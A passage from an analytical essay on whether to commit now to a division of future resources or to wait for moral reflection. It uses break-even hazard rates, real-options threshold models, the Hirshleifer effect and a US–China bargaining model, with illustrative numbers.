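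| Verdict is right | Value of deciding afterwards | Gain over committing now | Gain if value is linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 1.000 | 0.279 | 0.400 |
| 90% | 0.906 | 0.185 | 0.300 |
| 80% | 0.828 | 0.107 | 0.200 |
| 70% | 0.770 | 0.049 | 0.100 |
| 60% | 0.733 | 0.012 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.721 | 0 | 0 |

A verdict that is right 80% of the time is worth much less than 80% of what a perfect one is worth. This is partly because a coin toss is right half the time and is worth nothing, so only accuracy above 50% adds value. That value also grows roughly with the square of the extra accuracy. A 70% verdict is twice as far above 50% as a 60% verdict, so it is worth about four times as much.

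The gain grows this way because a weak verdict barely changes the decider's credences, so her old division is still nearly as good as the new best one. After a 60% verdict, her credence in A is either 0.69 or 0.5, and A's best share is 84% or 50%. But if she ignored the verdict and kept the original 69/31 division, she would lose only 0.011 in the first case and 0.014 in the second.

If value is linear, a weak verdict can be worth nothing. A 60% verdict for B makes the decider's credences equal, so she has no reason to move anything away from A. The foundation's head is in a similar position at 70%.

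The reliability of reflection therefore matters at least as much as whether it happens. In the main version of the example, raising the verdict's accuracy from 60% to 80% makes it nearly nine times as valuable. A long period of reflection that left people only slightly better informed would justify very little risk of the window closing.

### Would any finding change the division?

A decider who would choose the same shares whatever she learned gains nothing by waiting. This may describe many people. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that most people today would probably dismiss open-ended moral reflection, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or find their more reflective selves alien and unappealing.

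MacAskill and colleagues suggest that people estimate the chance of changing their minds from experience. Someone who has already studied ethics can count how often her views changed and how much each change affected what she should do. Others can look at people who have studied it. The philosopher Christian Tarsney objected that people may change their views because they are overconfident and react too strongly to each new argument. MacAskill and colleagues accept that this happens, but reply that overconfidence can also stop people from changing their minds when they should, as can self-interest and pressure to conform.

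Some important moral findings would not change how resources should be divided. Forethought's essay notes that two people who both became classical utilitarians could still disagree about which experiences are best and what kinds of brain would produce them most efficiently. Whoever holds a share can investigate such questions after the division. Waiting to divide helps only with findings that would move resources from one value system to another, so counting the full value of moral reflection as a benefit of waiting overstates the case for deferral.

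### Would those in power act on it?

*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises a related argument for waiting. Some people who are unsure whether humanity's future will be good argue for preserving it anyway, because later generations can still end it if they conclude that they should. The essay replies that people in the worst futures are very unlikely to have the ability or motivation to reflect carefully and stop. It quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who argue that most of the expected harm comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse choices than people would today. It also quotes Anthony DiGiovanni, who warns that once space settlement begins, the distances between civilisations could make it much harder for them to coordinate on any moral priority.

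It is easy to overstate the value of moral reflection by multiplying its average benefit by the overall chance that those in power will act on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that acting on reflection would improve a well-governed future by 10 and a badly governed one by 90, and that the two futures are equally likely. The average improvement is 50, so someone who thought there was an even chance that those in power would act on reflection might expect a gain of 25. But if only the well-governed future would act on it, the expected gain is half of 10, or 5.

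Even decent people may not act on what reflection would tell them. Forethought's essay gives the example of someone who buys her partner a birthday present even though she suspects that, after countless years of ethical thought, she would spend the money differently. The essay also says a brief explanation is unlikely to move people towards conclusions that took millions of years to reach, and compares the attempt to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest.

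Lukas Gloor, whom the forum essay also quotes, thinks that option value still has some force because our descendants will know more about the world and may still have serious risks to reduce, even after long reflection. A commenter adds that the argument for keeping options open works best when the same person makes the later choice. Jane, the donor unsure where to give her fortune, can usually rely on herself to act on what she learns next year, but parties to a division of the cosmos would be relying on whoever holds power later.

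Another commenter objects that the essay's title claims too much, since its argument is about extinction, not option value in general. That argument does not fully apply to dividing resources. Someone who defers a division has to judge whether later holders of power are likely to choose the shares better than today's, not whether anyone should exist. If today's parties are unusually willing to share, that is a reason to commit now.

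### Would different people's reflection converge?

The running example has one decider and one true theory. Rival parties who wait could all reflect well and still reach different conclusions.

People's present agreement is weak evidence that they would still agree after moral reflection. People with very different values all want health and wealth, but Forethought's essay argues that this is largely because these are useful for almost any goal. As technology lets people pursue their ultimate goals more directly, what they want diverges. A life that maximises pleasure might become an undifferentiated state of bliss with hardly any preferences, which someone who values satisfying preferences would not want. The essay compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same spot will still be close together after ten metres, but after a hundred miles even a small difference in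 direction will have taken them far apart.

The essay's main argument considers two views of morality. According to moral realism, there are moral facts that do not depend on anyone's attitudes. Careful thinkers might then reach the same beliefs, but they could find the truth so strange that they would not want to act on it. If moral beliefs automatically motivate the people who hold them, some people may prefer not to learn the truth. According to subjectivism, what is right for a person depends on her own preferences, perhaps after she has thought them through. People would then be motivated by their conclusions but would have little reason to reach the same ones. They could differ on how far to trust their intuitions, which arguments to accept and how much to let themselves change.

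Despite its pessimism, the essay argues that full agreement may not be necessary. If even a small minority reached the right view and cared about acting on it, they could trade with everyone else. The authors consider this the most likely route to a future that achieves most of what is possible, though only under the right conditions. William MacAskill, one of the two authors, previously estimated the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. After working through these arguments, he puts it at 5–10%.

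Waiting is worth less than the example suggests if reflection does not make moral views converge. The decider in the example gives everything to the true theory once she knows it, but rivals who still disagree after reflection will have to divide the resources anyway. They may still gain from learning what each of them wants most, because they will then know what to trade. But if they also learn who would win without a deal, they could lose their reason to insure each other against losing.

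### Could reflection make values worse?

Skyrms's prisoner avoids evidence because he expects it to corrupt his thinking, and a society could have the same worry. In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed separating deliberation from competition so that people could work out what they want without pressure from rivals. In response, Wei Dai questioned whether people know how to deliberate well without that pressure. He suggested that modern standards of reasoning spread largely through conquest and the need to compete, and might drift or decay once the pressure was gone. People also use their opinions to signal loyalty and intelligence, so standards of argument can change as fashions do.

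Dai thought that failures of deliberation would probably destroy well over 50% of the future's potential value. For example, people might fall for bad ideas and then ask their AI systems to lock those ideas in. Christiano guessed that "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, would destroy about 10%, and "hard" ones another 10%. He saw little evidence that societies backslide permanently. Dai answered that nobody can observe the far future, and pointed to what he saw as a severe decline in the quality of public argument at the time. Their estimates are guesses, and neither had data that could settle the matter.

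In the running example, suppose that reflection either finds the true theory or, with probability c, leads the decider to give everything to the false one. Waiting is then worth 1 − c, which is better than committing now only if c is below about 28%. If c were 20%, the sum of Christiano's two guesses, waiting would be worth 0.8 and she should wait. If c were above 50%, waiting would be worth less than 0.5 and she should commit.

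This comparison assumes that an early commitment escapes the damage. It might not, because people who receive a share now will still have to deliberate about how to use it. If bad deliberation destroyed half the value in either case, waiting would be worth 0.5 and committing about 0.36, so waiting would still be better. Christiano also thought that his first 10% came mainly from the ability to lock in a poor view, which a hasty commitment could do. Pessimism about deliberation favours committing early only if the commitment protects resources from later mistakes without locking in present ones.

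Overconfidence can also make reflection harmful, even when nobody's values are corrupted. A decision-maker who knows that a verdict is right 60% of the time gains a little from it. If she treats it as certain and gives everything to the theory it favours, her expected value falls to 0.6, which is 0.121 less than if she had committed without reflecting. Treating the verdict as certain makes reflection a loss whenever the verdict is right less than about 72% of the time.

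## The risk of expiry and the premium for irreversibility

McDonald and Siegel treat delay as reversible. In their example, a government that puts off building a canal through Everglades National Park can still build it later. Someone who puts off dividing future resources may not be able to divide them later, so whether she should wait depends on how likely the chance is to last.

### The break-even hazard

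Let V₀ be the value of committing now, V₁ the value of choosing after reflection if the window is still open, and F the value of the fallback. If the window survives until reflection ends with probability q, waiting is worth qV₁ + (1 − q)F. The decider should commit now if

V₀ > qV₁ + (1 − q)F

Suppose the window closes at a constant hazard rate λ, which is the chance per year that it closes, given that it is still open. The probability that it is still open after T years is then q = e^(−λT). We can now find the hazard rate at which committing and waiting are equally good.

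1. Subtract F from both sides, which gives V₀ − F > q(V₁ − F).
2. Divide by V₁ − F. The decider should commit if q is below (V₀ − F)/(V₁ − F).
3. Replace q with e^(−λT) and take logarithms. The break-even hazard is λ* = (1/T) ln(1 + (V₁ − V₀)/(V₀ − F)).

The fraction in the last formula compares what she would gain by learning, V₁ − V₀, with what she would lose if the window closed, V₀ − F. She should commit if the actual hazard is above λ* and wait if it is below.

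In the running example, which uses invented numbers, V₀ is 0.721 and F is 0.5. The table gives the break-even hazard for three of the accuracy levels in the previous section.

| Verdict is right | V₁ | Lowest survival probability that justifies waiting | Break-even hazard, 10 years of reflection | Break-even hazard, 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 1.000 | 44% | 8.2% a year | 0.82% a year |
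| 80% | 0.828 | 67% | 4.0% a year | 0.40% a year |
| 60% | 0.733 | 95% | 0.5% a year | 0.05% a year |

If reflection always leads to the right verdict, the decider should wait even when the chance to divide the resources is more likely than not to expire first. But if the verdict is right only 60% of the time, a 6% risk of expiry is enough to make deciding now the better choice.

The hazard and the length of reflection matter only through their product, so reflecting ten times as long requires a hazard one-tenth as high. A thousand-year reflection, which is within the range Ord has suggested, is worth waiting for only if the hazard is below about 0.08% a year (one in 1,200), even if the verdict is certain to be right.

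Losses from delay lower the break-even hazard further. If a division made after ten years is worth 10% less than the same division made now, the break-even hazard for perfect reflection falls from 8.2% to 5.9%. For a verdict that is right 80% of the time, it falls from 4.0% to 1.0%, because the loss from delay cancels most of what the decider would have gained by learning.

The formula also assumes that the decider learns nothing until a fixed date and then learns everything at once. Suppose instead that the answer could come at any time, with a constant chance m per year. Each year of waiting then brings an expected gain of m(V₁ − V₀) and an expected loss of λ(V₀ − F), so the break-even hazard is m(V₁ − V₀)/(V₀ − F). If the answer takes ten years on average, m is 0.1, and the break-even hazards are 12.6%, 4.9% and 0.6%. They are higher than before because the answer sometimes comes early,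 when the window is less likely to have closed. A decider who learns gradually has a further advantage, since she can stop partway and commit on what she knows. The figures in the table are therefore somewhat too favourable to committing.

### How bad the fallback is

The running example uses an even contest as the fallback, but others are possible. If theory A's side were certain to win, the fallback would be worth 0.6, because A is true with probability 0.6, and if B's side were certain to win, it would be worth 0.4. It would be worth nothing to the decider if the winner cared about neither theory's goals, and 0.707 if a stalemate happened to split the resources evenly.

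| If the window closes | F | Break-even hazard, perfect reflection | Right 80% of the time | Right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither theory gets anything | 0 | 3.3% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| B's side takes everything | 0.4 | 6.3% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| Either side takes everything, with even odds | 0.5 | 8.2% | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| A's side takes everything | 0.6 | 11.9% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| An even split by default | 0.707 | 30.4% | 21.6% | 6.3% |

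All the figures are annual hazards for ten years of reflection. As the value of the fallback, F, increases, the break-even hazard rises slowly at first and then very quickly as F approaches V₀. If events would divide the resources almost as well as the decider could, she loses little by missing the window and can accept a large risk of missing it. If the fallback were worth more than 0.721, she should never commit before reflecting.

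Estimating the fallback may matter as much as estimating the hazard. If the fallback is a default split rather than an even contest, the break-even hazard is nearly four times as high for perfect reflection and nearly twelve times as high for a 60% verdict.

If value is linear in resources, V₀ is 0.6, and the break-even hazard for ten years of perfect reflection is (1/10) ln 5, or about 16% a year, twice the figure under square-root value. The decider loses little if the window closes, because her best commitment, giving everything to A, is only slightly better than the even contest. The break-even hazard falls to 11% for a verdict that is right 80% of the time and to zero for one that is right 60% of the time, which has no value in the linear case.

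### Which hazards count

The hazard rate should exclude disasters that would also destroy a division people had already made. Counting everything that could go wrong during reflection would overstate the case for haste.

Human extinction is the clearest example. Suppose it has a hazard rate d and leaves nothing of value whether or not anyone has committed. Committing now is then worth e^(−dT)V₀, and waiting is worth e^(−dT)(qV₁ + (1 − q)F). The factor e^(−dT) cancels, so the break-even hazard does not change.

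Suppose the annual hazard is 4% that one side will pull ahead and refuse to share, and 6% that humanity will go extinct. If reflection is perfect, the decider should wait, because only the 4% affects her choice and it is below the break-even figure of 8.2%. If she compared the total of 10% with that figure, she would wrongly commit. The extinction risk gives her no reason to settle the shares early, though it may be an excellent reason to work on preventing extinction.

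The cancellation is exact only if committing leaves the risk of extinction unchanged and produces nothing of value before reflection ends. A division might reduce the risk, for instance by giving rivals less reason to fight. If committing now lowered the chance of extinction during the ten years from 10% to 5%, the break-even hazard would fall from 8.2% to 6.5% for perfect reflection, and from 4.0% to 2.3% for a verdict that is right 80% of the time. If the verdict were right only 60% of the time, the decider should commit even if the window were certain to stay open, because the reduction in extinction risk would be worth more than the knowledge gained by waiting.

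An event that ends the chance to make a deal can also break an existing one without destroying anything else. Forethought's paper on agreements points out that a party powerful enough to take everything would have a strong reason to abandon a deal it had signed, since reputational damage and sanctions would no longer threaten it. The possibility that such a party will emerge favours committing early only to the extent that the earlier deal would hold.

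Let s be the chance that a commitment survives the event that closes the window, and suppose that the decider gets the fallback if it does not. The break-even hazard becomes

λ* = (1/T) ln(1 + (V₁ − V₀)/(s(V₀ − F)))

When s is 1, this formula reduces to the earlier one. When s is 0.25, the three break-even hazards rise from 8.2%, 4.0% and 0.5% to 18.0%, 10.8% and 2.0%. As s approaches zero, the break-even hazard grows without limit, because a commitment that fails whenever the window closes gives no protection against that event.

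The hazards that favour early agreement are therefore those that remove the chance to agree later but leave existing agreements in force. Settlement of space could be one, if the people who leave early are out of reach of later negotiations but carry the agreed shares with them. A loss of interest in bargaining is another, if courts or treaties still bind the parties to earlier agreements. A revolution that cancels old treaties but leaves everyone able to negotiate new ones favours waiting, because it harms only those who committed early.

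### Whether people will honour the commitment

A commitment can also fail in ordinary ways, whether or not the window has closed. Let h₀ be the chance that people honour a commitment made now, and h₁ the chance that they honour one made after reflection. If a commitment fails, the decider gets the fallback. Committing now is worth F + h₀(V₀ − F), and waiting is worth F + qh₁(V₁ − F). The break-even hazard then changes by

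(1/T) ln(h₁/h₀)

If h₀ and h₁ are equal, this is zero. Doubt about whether people will keep their word reduces the advantage of early and late commitments in the same proportion, so it is not by itself a reason to wait. But if h₀ is 0.6 and h₁ is 0.9, the break-even hazard rises by about 4.1 percentage points, to 12.2%, 8.0% and 4.6% at the three accuracy levels. This matters most when reflection is weak. With a 60% verdict, nearly all the value of waiting comes from making a more reliable commitment, not from learning which theory is true. A decider who has already allowed for broken commitments through s should leave those failures out of h₀.

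Later commitments would probably be more reliable. Great powers have no higher authority to enforce their agreements, and Forethought expects monitoring and enforcement methods to be relatively untested if the parties sign early. More advanced AI might later let each side set up systems that enforce the terms even against the side that built them. In private deals, most common-law courts do not let people sign away income from a contract that does not yet exist, which could rule out many early agreements about space resources. An early commitment must also last through the years of reflection, when someone may try to escape it.

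None of this is certain, and Forethought also warns that decision-makers may find the most promising enforcement systems too strange to trust. If waiting made commitments slightly less reliable, lowering reliability from h₀ = 0.95 to h₁ = 0.90, the loss would cancel the whole benefit of a 60% verdict. The decider should then commit now, even if the window were certain to stay open.

### Paying to keep the window open

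The decider may be able to reduce the hazard. The value of doing so depends on what she would do otherwise. The table shows the gain in the running example from lowering the annual hazard over ten years, assuming she chooses the better of committing and waiting.

| Change in annual hazard | Gain, perfect reflection | Gain, right 80% of the time | Gain, right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 20% to 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
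| From 10% to 5% | 0.082 | 0 | 0 |
| From 5% to 2.5% | 0.086 | 0.035 | 0 |
| From 5% to zero | 0.197 | 0.107 | 0.012 |

Halving a 20% hazard is worth nothing, because waiting would still be too dangerous and the decider would commit anyway. If reflection is perfect, halving a 10% hazard is worth a lot, because waiting then becomes the better choice. Small efforts to protect the window can therefore be wasted unless they are part of a larger effort that brings the hazard below break-even.

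With square-root value, these gains can justify large sacrifices. A decider with access to perfect reflection should be willing to give up as much as 19% of all future resources, whatever happens afterwards, to lower the hazard from 10% to 5%. A decider with an 80% verdict should be willing to give up as much as 9% to lower it from 5% to 2.5%. Halving the time that reflection takes would have exactly the same effect as halving the hazard, so research that speeds up reflection is another possible use of the same money.

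A balance of power is one way to keep the chance to agree a division from expiring, because each party still needs the other's agreement. Forethought describes a plan in which two powers grow in proportion and each retaliates if the other grows too fast. It compares this to the SALT and START treaties, which limited nuclear arsenals and relied on satellites and inspections. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also limited defences, so that each side stayed vulnerable to the other. Forethought proposes balanced growth to enforce a division that the powers have already agreed, but it could also protect their chance to agree one later. The weakness in both cases is that a power might secretly develop the technology it needs to break away.

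### The investment threshold

In McDonald and Siegel's model, unlike the two-period one, an investor can act at any moment, and the benefit of acting changes continuously. The model gives the size of the irreversibility premium, which is the margin of benefit required before acting irreversibly now is better than waiting.

Let B be the present value of a project's benefits and K the project's fixed cost. B follows a geometric Brownian motion, so its percentage changes are random and do not depend on its past changes or current size. Its average growth rate is the drift μ, its volatility is σ, and the investor discounts the future at rate r. She chooses a threshold C and invests when B first reaches it.

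A dollar that she will receive at that moment is worth (B/C)^β today, where β depends on the drift, the volatility and the discount rate. Her opportunity is therefore worth (C − K)(B/C)^β. A higher threshold gives her a larger profit, but she has to wait longer for it. The value is highest when

C/K = β/(β − 1)

Mason and Weeds (2009), in *Investment, Uncertainty and Pre-emption*, give β explicitly for a model with the same kind of random benefits:

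β = ½ − μ/σ² + √((½ − μ/σ²)² + 2r/σ²)

If the drift is zero and the discount rate equals σ², then β is 2 and the investor should wait until the benefit is twice the cost. A discount rate of 4% and volatility of 20% meet this condition, since 0.2² is 0.04.

To add the risk of expiry, McDonald and Siegel suppose that the benefit could fall to zero at a random moment, making the opportunity worthless. With a constant hazard λ, the chance that the opportunity still exists after t years is e^(−λt). Multiplying this by the ordinary discount factor, e^(−rt), gives e^(−(r + λ)t). The hazard therefore affects the investor's decision like a higher discount rate, and r + λ replaces r in the formula for β. Ano (2026), in *Multiple Stopping and Exercise Boundaries for American Put Options*, proves a similar result for an option that its holder can exercise several times. The result requires the random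 end of the contract to be independent of the asset's price, and the hazard changes only the discount rate, not the drift of the price.

The table applies the formula with zero drift, a 4% discount rate and 20% volatility. The last column shows the opportunity's value per dollar of cost when the benefit equals the cost, so investing at once would earn nothing.

| Annual hazard | β | Required ratio of benefit to cost | Value of the opportunity when B = K |
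|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 2.00 | $0.25 |
| 4% | 2.56 | 1.64 | $0.18 |
| 8% | 3.00 | 1.50 | $0.15 |
| 20% | 4.00 | 1.33 | $0.11 |
| 100% | 7.73 | 1.15 | $0.05 |

A 20% hazard reduces the irreversibility premium from 100% of the cost to 33%. The premium never disappears, because the investor can always wait a few more days for news at a small risk. Even when the opportunity lasts only one year on average, the benefit must exceed the cost by 15%.

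An opportunity can also shrink gradually. If the hazard is zero but the benefit falls by an average of 5% a year, β is again 4 and the required ratio is 1.33. This decline therefore reduces the premium as much as a 20% annual risk of losing the opportunity completely. McDonald and Siegel found that waiting for a margin of up to 20% could be best even when the investor expected the benefit to fall by a quarter over the next year.

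The two-period model has a similar premium. Committing yields V₀ but gives up the fallback F, so V₀ must exceed F by at least q(V₁ − F). With perfect reflection, this margin is 0.5 if the window is certain to stay open, 0.34 at a 4% hazard over ten years and 0.07 at a 20% hazard. V₀ exceeds F by 0.221, which is enough only at the 20% hazard.

In the threshold model, a danger to finished projects makes an investor more reluctant to invest, whereas extinction cancelled out in the two-period model. Suppose that a project costs $100 and pays a fluctuating annual income with zero drift. With no hazard, the investor should wait until the income reaches $8, which makes the project worth $200. If a 20% hazard threatens only the chance to invest, the required income falls to $5.33. If the same hazard would also end the income from a finished project, the required income rises to $32, because the investor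 pays the cost at once but may never receive most of the income. In the running example, by contrast, extinction would destroy the fallback as well as the division, so it reduces the benefit and the cost of committing in the same proportion.

### Why moral credences fit this model badly

The threshold model suits assets such as oil fields and factories, whose value can keep rising or falling indefinitely. A decider's credence in a moral theory, however, must stay between 0 and 1. In the running example, the value of the best division ranges from 0.707, when her credences are equal, to 1, when she is certain, so it never exceeds twice the fallback of 0.5. If she applied the rule that the benefit must be twice the cost, she would therefore wait until she was certain.

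Credences also tend to settle. An ideal reasoner cannot expect her credence to move in a particular direction, and probability theory limits how much it can move in total. If her credence is p, the expected sum of the squares of its future changes is at most p(1 − p). At a credence of 0.6 the limit is 0.24, so typical changes of 0.1 a year could continue for no more than 24 years, because each year uses up 0.01 of that limit. Geometric Brownian motion has no such limit, so an investor always has as much news ahead of her as when she started. For someone reflecting on values, the benefit of waiting another year should eventually become small, even if she never becomes certain.

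The two cases also differ in which news makes waiting worthwhile. An investor who learns that oil prices have fallen is glad she waited, and she may never drill. News about moral theories improves the decider's prospects whichever theory it favours, provided she can still choose the shares, because stronger evidence for B lets her give more to B. If she had committed early, she would regret it if the evidence moved far enough in either direction.

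The standard results about volatility can't safely be applied here either. McDonald and Siegel note that higher volatility can reduce the value of waiting when the process is near a lower limit from which it cannot return. Certainty is a limit of this kind for an ideal reasoner, since no evidence can move a credence away from 0 or 1. The two-period model is cruder, but it uses the decider's actual credences and the accuracy of what she expects to learn, so it is the better guide for dividing resources. The threshold model is more useful for the parts of the problem that resemble market prices, such as changes in the value of the resources.

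### When more uncertainty means less delay

In the standard model, greater uncertainty makes an investor wait longer and makes her opportunity more valuable, but economists have found exceptions. Mason and Weeds show that the threat of a rival acting first puts an upper limit on the leader's threshold. In *Real Options with Unknown-Date Events*, Gutiérrez Arnaiz and Ruiz-Aliseda (2003) found other exceptions by studying uncertainty about when a bad event will occur, which is closer to the problem of an opportunity that may expire.

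In one model, a firm can launch a product at a fixed cost. Profits in the market grow until an unknown date and then decline. The firm enters once the market has grown for long enough, and stays out if the market peaks before then. The main danger is that the market will peak just after the firm has paid to enter.

To isolate the effect of risk, they spread out the possible dates of the peak without changing the average date. They prove that the greater risk brings entry forward if and only if it lowers the hazard rate at the firm's planned entry date. The spread of dates matters to the firm only through its effect on the chance that the peak will come immediately after it invests.

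In their numerical example, the peak comes after two periods on average. When the variance of the peak's date rises from 5 to 8 and then to 40, the best entry date becomes earlier, moving from 0.58 to 0.56 and then to 0.20. The value of the opportunity rises from 560 to 627 and then falls to 598. The example shows that the standard results can fail, but it uses only one type of probability distribution and one set of costs, so it doesn't establish how often this happens.

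The event in their model harms a firm that has already invested, while a closing window harms someone who has not yet committed, so their conclusion about early entry does not directly apply here. But in the running example, uncertainty about the closing date can also either strengthen or weaken the case for waiting. Suppose reflection takes ten years and is perfect.

| Possible closing dates | Average | Chance that reflection finishes first | Value of waiting for the verdict | Better choice |
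|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 12 for certain | Year 12 | 100% | 1.00 | Wait |
| Year 4 (60%) or year 24 (40%) | Year 12 | 40% | 0.70 | Commit |
| Year 6 for certain | Year 6 | 0% | 0.50 | Commit |
| Year 1 (50%) or year 11 (50%) | Year 6 | 50% | 0.75 | Wait |

To choose between committing and waiting, the decider needs to know the probability that the window will stay open until reflection is finished, not just how long it will last on average. Uncertainty about the closing date is a reason to commit when the average is year 12, because it adds a chance that the window will close too soon, but a reason to wait when the average is year 6, because it adds a chance that the window will last long enough.

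The same applies if she is unsure about the hazard rate itself. Suppose it is equally likely to be 2% or 18% a year. She should wait, even though the average hazard of 10% is above the break-even hazard of 8.2%. The survival probability over ten years is 82% at the lower rate and 17% at the higher one, for an average of 49%. This is more than the 44% she needs, and waiting is worth 0.746. Using the average hazard would have given a survival probability of only 37% and led her to commit by mistake.

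She can also learn about the hazard by waiting. If the window is still open after five years, the chance that the hazard is the lower one rises from 50% to 69%. The window then has a 75% chance of staying open for the remaining five years, so her reasons for waiting are stronger than when she began.

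## Agreements that depend on shared uncertainty

When the parties are rivals, learning can end the chance of a deal, but the break-even hazard calculation includes learning as a benefit of waiting and expiry as a separate danger.

### How information can make everyone worse off

If everyone learned in January which houses would burn that year, the owners of safe houses would stop buying fire insurance and no insurer would sell it to the others. Unless the warning helped people prevent the fires, the damage would be the same, and the unlucky owners would bear all of it.

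Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, analysed this problem in an economy with one good, corn, and two possible future states of the world. People own different amounts of corn in each state and can trade claims that pay out in only one of them. If someone announces the true state before trading opens, claims on the other state become worthless, so people can no longer insure themselves by trading. People with plenty of corn in the announced state gain and the rest lose, but nobody knows beforehand which group they will be in. Hirshleifer concluded that a community of risk-averse people would pay an outsider who knew the true state to keep quiet until they had traded.

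The announcement does no harm if people trade before it, because they have already insured each other. Hirshleifer also assumed at this stage that nobody could change what they produced. If they could, public information would help them produce the right things, and they would have to weigh that gain against the extra risk.

Forethought illustrates the effect with two agents, A and B, and two equally likely states. In the first state A has 100 units of resources and B has 25, and in the second A has 25 and B has 100. Each agent values r units at √r. Without a deal, each has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5. If they agree in advance to pool everything and split it equally, each has 62.5 units in either state, which is worth about 7.91.

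If they learn the state before they sign, the agent with 100 units has no reason to give up 37.5 of them, so they make no deal. Each agent's expected utility before the news is then 7.5 again. A guaranteed 56.25 units gives the same utility, so each agent should be willing to give up as much as 6.25 units to delay the news until after they sign.

Good's theorem about free information does not apply here, because the news removes each agent's option of making an agreement with the other, who will no longer sign.

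The total does not show the loss, because the two agents have 125 units between them in either state. Schlee (2001), in *The Value of Information in Efficient Risk-Sharing Arrangements*, proves a general result of this kind for markets where total demand is the same as if one imaginary person owned all the wealth. In these markets, better information makes every real person worse off, while the imaginary owner is indifferent to it.

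The uncertainty also has to be shared. If A alone learned the state, A would agree to pool only when it was about to have 25 units. If B knew that A had inside information, B would treat A's willingness to sign as a warning and refuse. Yet each side has a motive to find out. In Hirshleifer's model, a trader who secretly learns the state can sell worthless claims at the old prices, and her profit is entirely other people's loss. Rival powers may likewise spend heavily on finding out who is ahead, even if both then lose the chance of a deal.

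Economists call this loss the Hirshleifer effect. Gottardi and Rahi (2010), in *Value of Information in Competitive Economies with Incomplete Markets*, contrast it with the Blackwell effect, the gain from acting on better information. They show that if people lack contracts for enough of the risks they face, some changes in information make everyone better off and others make everyone worse off.

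Eckwert and Zilcha (2003), in *Incomplete risk sharing arrangements and the value of information*, find that in an economy with production, information has positive value if it concerns risks that people cannot trade. Information about tradable risks can be harmful if people are risk-averse enough. This suggests a limit on the argument for early deals. If two powers could never have made a binding agreement to divide the resources, learning which of them would win does them no harm, because they had no insurance to lose.

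### Three kinds of early deal

Forethought describes three kinds of deal that the parties must make early or not at all. In the first, they are uncertain about their relative shares, as A and B are. Both are risk-averse, and each agrees to give up some of its share if it comes out ahead in return for protection if it falls behind.

In the second kind, the parties are uncertain about the total. Suppose the total is equally likely to be 200 units or 20, and Annie and Bob will each own half. Annie is risk-neutral, while Bob's utility is the logarithm of what he owns. Bob agrees to give Annie 30 units if the total is 200, and Annie agrees to give Bob 8 if it is 20. The last column of the table gives their certainty equivalents, the guaranteed amounts they would value as highly as these gambles.

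| | Large total | Small total | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annie, no deal | 100 | 10 | 55 |
| Annie, with the deal | 130 | 2 | 66 |
| Bob, no deal | 100 | 10 | 31.6 |
| Bob, with the deal | 70 | 18 | 35.5 |

Both parties gain because they differ in how much they mind risk. They could also trade if one of them had better uses for resources in one of the two cases. Forethought gives the example of someone who cares more than her partner about owning resources if those resources turn out to be effective at reducing wild animal suffering.

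The third kind of deal is about moral stakes. Suppose Ava and Ben each own 50 units whatever happens, and there is a 10% chance that a totalist theory, which values the sum of wellbeing, is correct. Ava thinks a unit would do 100 times as much good if totalism is correct as it would otherwise. Ben values resources equally in both cases. Without a deal, Ava's expected impact is 0.1 × 100 × 50 + 0.9 × 50 = 545, and Ben's expected holding is 50. Ben agrees to give Ava his 50 units if totalism is correct, in return for 6 of hers if it is not. Ava's expected impact rises to about 1,040 and Ben's expected holding to 50.4.

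Ava cannot do much better than double her impact with Ben, because he has only 50 units to sell in the case that matters to her. In a large market she could sell everything she would own if totalism is false. Let q be the probability that totalism is correct and m the number of times more good that a unit would then do. At fair prices, each unit she owns in both cases buys 1/q units in the important one, so the trade multiplies her expected impact by

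m/(qm + 1 − q)

With q = 0.1 and m = 100, this is about 9.2. As m increases, it approaches 1/q, which is 10. Even if Ava thought the stakes were a trillion times higher in the important case, she could multiply her impact by at most 10, because the exchange rate for resources in that case depends on how likely it is.

This calculation assumes that someone can settle the question correctly. Forethought suggests that the parties could agree on an AI model as arbiter, along with the exact question and the date, and cancel the deal if the model reaches no conclusion. If the arbiter were right only 80% of the time, its verdict would be totalism 26% of the time, and most of those verdicts would be wrong. Ava would have to buy units that pay out based on the verdict rather than the truth, and the most she could gain from the market would fall from 9.2 times to about 2.9 times (this reference's own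 figure).

### The great-power model

Forethought's most detailed model covers a deal between the United States and China about their relative shares. Without a deal, one of them gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take control of almost everything. The winner gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser gets 1. Each side's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so 10,000 units are worth 4 and 1 unit is worth 0.

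Let p be the probability that the United States would win. Its expected utility without a deal is 4p, and China's is 4(1 − p). Their certainty equivalents are therefore 10^(4p) and 10^(4(1 − p)). At even odds both are 100 units, so each side would accept any guaranteed amount above 100 in place of an even chance of 10,000. The surplus from a deal is what remains of the 10,000 units after each side has received its certainty equivalent:

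S(p) = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p))

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the other side would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Both sides prefer an even split to a race if the leader's chance of winning is about 92% or less. Above that, a deal is still possible, but the leader must receive more than half.

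Forethought proves that the expected surplus can only fall as the parties learn more about who would win:

1. Both sides are rational and see the same evidence, so neither can expect the odds to move in a particular direction. Today's p is the average of the values that p might have tomorrow.
2. The second derivative of the surplus is S″(p) = −16(ln 10)²(10^(4p) + 10^(4(1 − p))). This is always negative, so the graph of S curves downward everywhere.
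3. For a function with this shape, the average of its values is never higher than its value at the average (Jensen's inequality). The expected surplus tomorrow is therefore no higher than the surplus today.

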